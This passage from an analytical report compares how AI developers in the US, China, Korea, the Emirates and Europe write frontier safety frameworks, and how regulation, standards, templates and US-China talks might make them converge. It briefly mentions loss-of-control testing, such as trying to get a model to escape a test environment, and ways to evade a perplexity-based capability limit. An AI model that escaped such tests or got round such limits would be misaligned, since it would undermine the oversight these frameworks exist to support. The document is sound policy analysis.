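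| Strictest response | The highest level of safeguards and security | Do not deploy | An impact assessment before launch and further tests afterwards |
| Who oversees it | A governance board for frontier AI | The board of directors | The board of directors |

The new version no longer has the three-month tests, the sixfold trigger or the "do not deploy" box, and it doesn't mention loss of control or biochemical weapons. Its strictest category is for services with a high impact in fields that South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, treats as high-impact.

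Naver says it made the change because it is building AI into search, shopping and other services, because those services now combine its own models with other companies' models, and because the law has changed. Song Dae-seop, who leads its AI safety policy, said the challenge had grown from making one model safe to running services for tens of millions of people (Lee, 2026, *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services*).

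This is a reasonable point. Even the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, admits in its *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that capability thresholds alone may miss how people will use a system. But Naver could have kept its tests for dangerous models and added the new tests for services. If its next model is good at designing toxins, the 2026 version will give staff little guidance until somebody builds the model into a service.

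### How well the predictions hold up

Culture is the weakest explanation for who writes a framework. G42 and Naver, both based outside the West, have written one, and DeepSeek has chosen almost the same four risks as the EU Code. Companies from the same country also differ widely. Stelling and colleagues scored nine American frameworks, with results from 11% for Magic to 34% for Anthropic. In the Emirates, G42 has a framework, but the Technology Innovation Institute, which also promised one in Seoul, was still on METR's list of companies without one in December 2025.

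xAI is the clearest American exception. Its draft framework had specific capability thresholds, but the final version of August 2025 did not. Grok 4, which xAI had released the month before, exceeded the draft's limits in tests of hacking ability. The final version also states that "the expected benefits of model deployment may outweigh the risks" that a benchmark identifies, as the Future of Life Institute notes. An American address evidently doesn't guarantee an American-style commitment. Culture explains more about what companies add to the list of dangers, such as political content in China or the Korean test data at Naver.

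Regulation explains more of the difference between companies. Naver rewrote its framework within six months of the AI Basic Act taking effect and borrowed the Act's categories, although changes in its business may also have prompted the rewrite. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) appears to show Zhipu reporting a policy of notifying only a regulator, and OpenAI and xAI having no written duty to notify any outside body. Having a regulator to report to makes it easier for a company to say nothing in public, but some companies publish anyway. DeepSeek published its policy although no Chinese rule required it to, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI report to Brussels and still publish at home.

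Liability does not explain the differences between countries. American companies face the largest claims from investors and the juries most willing to punish them, yet they have published most of the detailed promises. Liability may still affect the wording. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development. These phrases could reflect legal caution or engineers' uncertainty about what the next model will be able to do.

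The prediction that developers adopt thresholds as they near the frontier is partly right. Naver, G42 and Cohere all wrote frameworks without leading models, and METR includes a sample framework for "pre-frontier" developers in its *Published company policies*. A company further behind can also write a narrower framework. Cohere's left out AI that acts autonomously or copies itself, on the grounds that research into such dangers was immature. The timing of companies' decisions fits the prediction better. By early 2026 Chinese models were closer to American ones than ever before, and DeepSeek's policy followed later that year. Naver, by contrast, shifted from its own frontier models towards services built on several companies' models, and dropped the parts of its framework that dealt with frontier models.

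Releasing open weights doesn't prevent a company from having a framework, but it does change what the framework covers. Meta and DeepSeek both concentrate on whether to release a model. This pattern holds up well for the companies that wrote a framework, but it doesn't explain why Mistral and Alibaba, which also release weights, had published nothing comparable.

The five explanations leave out the organisations that help companies write their frameworks. METR helped to develop the idea that Anthropic adopted, METR and SaferAI advised G42, and DeepSeek drew on a framework that Concordia AI had co-written. These organisations brought a ready-made structure and experience with testing. These few cases can't prove that such help is necessary, and companies that already want a framework are more likely to look for it. Still, such help would explain why two companies in the same country, with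 the same laws and similar ambitions, can make very different commitments.

### What carries over and what changes

The list of severe risks is the easiest part to adopt elsewhere. Biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control appear in American, European and Chinese documents, and G42's framework and Naver's first framework each covered at least some of them. Tests can be adopted too, because a biology or hacking benchmark works much the same in China as in the United States.

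Tiered systems are fairly easy to copy. G42 has four levels of safeguards, DeepSeek has three tiers, and CAICT sorted its fifteen models into classes from "controllable" to high risk. Companies in different countries can therefore do similar technical work even when their public documents look very different.

The decision-makers vary more between companies. At Anthropic, two executives make the decision about a model. At Naver, the board of directors makes it, and at DeepSeek, the ethics committee makes it for riskier open releases. These differences are probably harmless as long as somebody in the company can stop a release in practice.

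Chinese rules require a provider that discovers illegal content or misuse to stop it promptly, fix the problem and inform the authorities. In 2025, Anthropic voluntarily promised to notify the American government if a model needed stronger protection than its basic standard (Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025)). The Chinese duty is stricter, but it applies only after something has gone wrong, whereas Anthropic's promise applied before any misuse.

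The type of threshold can change as well. G42 describes fixed abilities, Naver now looks at how people use a service, and DeepSeek compares its models with its rivals' models. Stelling and colleagues found that several of the twelve companies they studied also measure risk relative to competitors, so DeepSeek's choice isn't especially Chinese.

Publication is the part of a threshold system most likely to be dropped when another country adopts it. According to ChinAI, CAICT reported how many models fell into each risk class but kept most of the individual results anonymous. If China adopted the emergency proposal, companies would write thresholds and test their models against them, and perhaps only the regulator would know the results. That could make Chinese models safer, but a foreign government deciding whether to trust one would still have very little evidence.

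## How the formats could converge

Five things could push developers towards similar safety commitments: the rules of large markets, technical standards, shared templates and evaluators, agreements between governments, and agreements among the developers themselves. Governments and companies announce far more of these than they carry out, so a useful test for each is whether any developer has changed a published document because of it.

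### Market access

The EU Code of Practice is the most obvious candidate for making the formats converge, because the AI Act behind it applies to any developer that offers a model in the EU. But it has had little visible effect on what American companies publish. The best example is Google DeepMind, which added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, two months after the Code listed it as a risk that every signatory must cover. Google signed the Code, which may have prompted the change, but Google DeepMind attributed the change to its own research on manipulation.

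xAI moved the other way and dropped the capability thresholds from its public framework after signing the Code's safety chapter. It may have written something quite different for the AI Office, where outsiders can't read it.

California has a clearer record than the EU. Anthropic published a new compliance framework within three months of the governor signing SB 53. The EU's fines are larger, but California's law makes publication the default, which probably has more effect on what outsiders can see.

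#### Chinese open-weight models in Europe

DeepSeek chose almost the same four risks as the Code, which is the best sign that the Code has influenced a Chinese developer. However, DeepSeek hasn't signed the Code and could have taken the risks from another source.

The Act's computing threshold may have spared some well-known Chinese models. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter and token, that comes to

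6 × 3.7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.48 × 10¹³ ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations,

about a third of the 10²⁵ at which the EU presumes systemic risk. DeepSeek's newer models may well exceed the threshold, but a company that is short of chips has a reason to train efficiently, and the more efficiently it trains, the longer it stays outside the rules.

If a Chinese model has systemic risk, the duties normally stay with the company that trained it. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a European company that adapts someone else's model becomes a provider only if it uses more than about a third of the compute used to train the original, which hardly any customer does. The AI Office would have to get answers from a company in Hangzhou or Beijing, and it couldn't recall copies that Europeans had already downloaded.

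A developer can also try to stay out of the European market. Tencent's licence for its Hunyuan open models excludes the EU. European law has probably influenced this published document, but the exclusion moves Tencent away from the EU's rules rather than towards them. Under the same guidelines, a company that builds a model with such an exclusion into a product for the EU market counts as the model's provider, so the duties fall on a firm that did not train the model and may know little about it.

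European pressure has worked on a smaller matter. In January 2026 Italy's competition authority closed a case against DeepSeek after the company promised clearer warnings that its chatbot can make things up. DeepSeek is evidently willing to change its warnings to users in order to keep access to a European market. But the case concerned ordinary consumer protection, and a warning about false answers is a much lighter commitment than a promise to withhold a model.

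### International standards

A standard on frontier risk could spread further than the Code, partly because California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their frameworks. If a standards body agreed on how to test whether a model can help with biological weapons, every large developer under the law would have to address that standard in its framework.

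The three main bodies are a long way from this.

| Body | What it writes | Severe risks | Chinese participation | Timetable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the international committee for AI standards | Terminology, risk management and ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI inside an organisation | No capability thresholds in ISO/IEC 42001 | The Standardization Administration of China is a voting member | ISO/IEC 42001 came out in December 2023 |
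| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, its European counterpart | Standards to support the AI Act, starting with high-risk systems | Not the focus of the first standards | No vote; Chinese companies can take part through European branches | The first deadline was April 2025; the main high-risk rules now apply from December 2027 |
| NIST, the American standards institute | A voluntary risk management framework and guidance on misuse of powerful models | The draft misuse guidance covers chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks | No formal role, but anyone can comment on drafts | Framework in January 2023; second draft of the misuse guidance in January 2025 |

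ISO/IEC 42001 is the AI standard that companies use most. It requires an organisation to set an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct what it finds. An outside body can then certify the organisation. Anthropic received a certificate in January 2025, and China adopted the text as a national standard in 2024, so American and Chinese companies can already follow the same standard.

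But the standard covers how decisions about risk are documented and lets each organisation choose how much risk to accept. A company could keep excellent records, make a manager responsible for every task and hold a valid certificate without ever asking whether its model helps people make weapons.

The Chinese experts who have written most about severe risks are also not necessarily the ones who negotiate AI standards abroad. TC260, which wrote China's frameworks on loss of control, is the counterpart of the international committee for information security, not of SC 42. The China Electronics Standardization Institute, which is linked to the industry ministry, does much of China's work for SC 42.

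International standards have had at least an indirect effect on safety commitments. The Shanghai framework took its steps (identify, analyse, evaluate and treat each risk) from ISO's general standard on risk management, and DeepSeek's policy refers to the framework's red lines. The connection is weak, and it concerns the order of the steps more than any limit on risk. A new ISO standard also typically takes about three years, and a developer releases several generations of models in that time. Standards bodies are better suited to agreeing on how to run and report a test than on which results are too dangerous.

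### Templates and shared evaluators

A company that wants a framework can start from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which is written from the perspective of an imaginary developer and is in the public domain, so anyone can copy it. The August version drew mainly on the EU Code and, to a lesser extent, on common elements of existing company frameworks. The November version added California's SB 53 and marks which passages come from which law.

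Most of the example framework suits both the European Union and California. The November version adds a section on risk reports about a company's internal use of its models, and it has the company publish summaries where the EU's Code alone would leave doubt about whether it must. A developer could apparently use one framework to meet both sets of rules, though METR warns that the example may not fully comply with either.

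The text is more specific than most real frameworks. A model reaches one sample threshold for cyberattacks if it can solve, half of the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company would have to protect its weights well enough to stop most attackers from stealing them. Before releasing it, the company would have to check the identity of customers who want the advanced hacking abilities. The company would also run quick tests during training each time the model's effective computing power doubled.

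METR says it doesn't believe the November version reduces risks to acceptable levels, and that it wouldn't recommend the text if the law didn't require something like it. A company with little interest in safety could fill in the blanks and have a respectable document in a few days. The identity check also wouldn't protect open-weight models, so DeepSeek or Mistral would have to replace an important safeguard.

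No developer is known to have published a framework based on the template. But the Code already had much in common with American companies' practice. In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues searched the public documents of more than a dozen companies for passages matching the measures in the third draft of the Code's safety chapter. They found matches from at least five companies for most measures, but from two or fewer for some. They don't treat a match as proof of compliance. The result suggests that much of the convergence between Europe and America came from the Code's drafters turning existing company practice into a regulator's requirements.

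Evaluators have influenced developers' published safety commitments more than templates have. METR and SaferAI advised G42 on its framework, and Concordia AI tested a model for DeepSeek shortly before DeepSeek published a policy with a passage that closely resembles Concordia's own text. Apart from legal requirements, these are the clearest cases of such influence.

Evaluators, unlike diplomats, can do some of their work without Beijing's permission. Anyone can download a Chinese open-weight model and test it, so METR or the British AI Security Institute can compare it with American models. Chinese evaluators can test released American models through a programming interface, but they don't get the access to internal data that Anthropic gave METR. Companies on both sides could correct this imbalance by giving the same outside evaluator the same access.

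### Reports and institutes set up by governments

The G7 countries agreed on a code of conduct for AI developers in 2023 through the Hiroshima process. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, opened a reporting framework for the code, in which companies answer a questionnaire on how they identify risks, secure their models, handle incidents and label AI-generated content. The OECD publishes the answers.

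The first round of the questionnaire produced new public documents from twenty organisations, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several large Japanese companies. Because they all answered the same questions, readers can compare companies directly, which is hard to do with frameworks. But the questions are about what companies already do and there is no pass mark, so a company can answer fully without changing its thresholds, or even if it has none. No leading Chinese developer took part in the first round, and the process's origin in the G7 makes it an unattractive place for one to start.

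The network of AI safety institutes has a similar gap because China is not a member. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea and the EU, launched the network in San Francisco in November 2024. They have run joint tests, largely to find out why laboratories in different countries get different results from the same model. This work is necessary because a shared threshold is useless if the same model can pass in one country and fail in another. China's counterpart to the institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, wrote the 2025 version of the Chinese industry pledge but left out thresholds.

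Institutes can serve rivalry as well as cooperation. In September 2025 the American institute, by then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models. It tested the models' security and how often they repeated the Chinese government's narratives. Even if the security findings were sound, a Chinese company would be reluctant to treat the institute as a neutral examiner.

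### Talks between Washington and Beijing

China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI as part of a round of trade talks in September, according to China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month, the two sides agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

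The American and Chinese announcements of the agreement use different terms. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*) and said the leaders had agreed to use this term instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Xinhua's announcement calls the talks a dialogue on artificial intelligence and doesn't mention superintelligence.

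The Chinese plans for November were fairly specific. 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a social media account of China's state broadcaster, spoke to people involved in the negotiations for 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It listed three subjects:

- common categories and grades of risk, including what counts as a "major risk" and as serious loss of control;
- rules for reporting incidents: which ones, how fast, with what information, and what happens if a side doesn't report;
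- a wider framework in which more countries have a say.

The first subject is the one that could change companies' documents, because if the governments agreed on what serious loss of control means, developers in both countries could write thresholds around the same definition. Agreeing on the second would be harder, because even California and the EU disagree about whether companies must report some incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights.

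US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the November meeting in Shenzhen that the dialogue would include sharing testing methods and creating a direct alert channel (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Afterwards, he instead presented the agreement on human involvement in military decisions as a major achievement of the trip (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report). That agreement may be very valuable, but it concerns armies and places no requirements on a company that is about to release a model.

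In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion piece for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, Gilad Abiri (2026) argues that now that China and the United States have agreed to discuss risks, they should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

No developer is known to have changed a safety commitment because of the talks so far, but that is a harsh test for a process about three months old. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. An incident channel could help with that even if every company kept its present format. But the leaders' positions give little reason to expect binding rules soon. In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls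 for safety cooperation* (2026).

California may move faster than the federal government. State senator Jerry McNerney told Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天) that federal cooperation with China could be slow and that California could try things out first. The state can't negotiate a treaty, but it already has a law that requires AI companies to publish safety frameworks.

### Proposals to slow down or limit frontier AI

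#### Anthropic's pacing plan and China's answer

In an essay published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a worldwide slowdown in frontier AI development and said it would require cooperation with China. He also called for continued limits on China's access to advanced chips and warned that a Chinese lead would be a "grave danger". China's foreign ministry replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance, and the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" (ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026)).

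Beijing objected to who would set the pace and to being kept behind while it slowed down, but it did not reject the safety concerns. Two days after the essay, TC260 published version 3.0 of its framework, which warns about AI that improves itself. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, saw "more common ground than people might assume" between Amodei and the Chinese government, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). A plan that would keep one side at a permanent disadvantage is a poor basis for a common format, whatever its merits for American security.

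Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, reported that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. In the passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If a leading American company had a lead of that size and its Chinese rivals kept up their pace, a six-week delay would use up about 12% to 23% of it. Anthropic accepted a real competitive loss, which would grow quickly with longer delays.

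The essay also sets out five principles for legislation, which Mowshowitz (2026) lists in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* as risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies with access like that of employees, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. California, Illinois and the EU already require parts of the first two. The speed limit would be new, and would place a legal limit on all developers to address the danger behind Anthropic's AI research threshold.

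The plan changed Anthropic's behaviour, which is arguably better than changing a published commitment. But Amodei announced the delay in an essay, and Anthropic's policy didn't require it, so other companies have no format to adopt and outsiders can't hold Anthropic to another delay.

#### OpenAI's limits and the problem of measuring them

On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people, in *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that AI laboratories would agree on the limits and would need safeguards in place before each step up. This is essentially a capability threshold shared by several companies. It would remove one of the main weaknesses of the American format, which is that each company sets its own threshold.

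Companies would need a common measure. A week earlier OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity (Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. The tester gives the model a passage and records the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

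Suppose a passage has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. The product is 1/256, and the perplexity is 256^(1/4) = 4. The model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity means better prediction.

Perplexity is attractive for comparing countries because it doesn't depend on anyone's legal system or on what anquan means, and outsiders can calculate it for any open-weight model. However, companies split text into tokens differently, which can distort the comparison. If a second model gave the same passage the same total probability of 1/256 but split it into eight tokens, its perplexity would be 256^(1/8) = 2. It would look much better without predicting the passage any better. Testers can solve this by calculating the score per character. They would also have to choose a fair mix of Chinese,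 English and other languages, and keep the test passages secret so that developers couldn't train on them.

Even a carefully calculated score would be a poor limit on its own, because it measures only text prediction. A company could stop improving its model's predictions just short of the limit and then teach it to hack or do research through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying tasks and getting rewards. This would make the model more dangerous without changing its score.

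OpenAI's limit is still a proposal, so it doesn't yet pass the test. American companies would also hesitate to keep a limit that left out DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, because it would give these rivals time to catch up.

### What stands in the way

Rivalry affects all of these routes, as US export controls show. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asks what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if the United States also restricts China's access to computing power. The two countries might still cooperate in ways that don't depend on trust, such as reporting incidents or testing open weights. A joint slowdown would require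 far more trust, because each side would have to believe that the other had really slowed down.

Trade secrets are a more ordinary obstacle. A good framework explains how a company gets the best performance out of a model in tests, and competitors could use some of this information to build better models. In September, American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract abilities from American models, and China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless. An American company that believes the accusation won't share detailed test results with a Chinese one. Both might share their results with an evaluator that reports only whether a model passed, but they would first have to agree on the evaluator.

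The last obstacle is that developers can make the same written commitments and still follow different practices. Suppose an American and a Chinese developer both promise in their frameworks to "test for loss of control before release". One gives its model tools, removes its filters and spends a month trying to get it to escape from a test environment. The other asks its model 300 questions about whether it would obey a shutdown order.

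Agreement on testing methods would be more useful than agreement on terms. If developers in Beijing, Paris and San Francisco ran the same test under the same conditions and published their scores, readers could compare their models even if one company called the limit a "red line" and another called it a "critical capability level".
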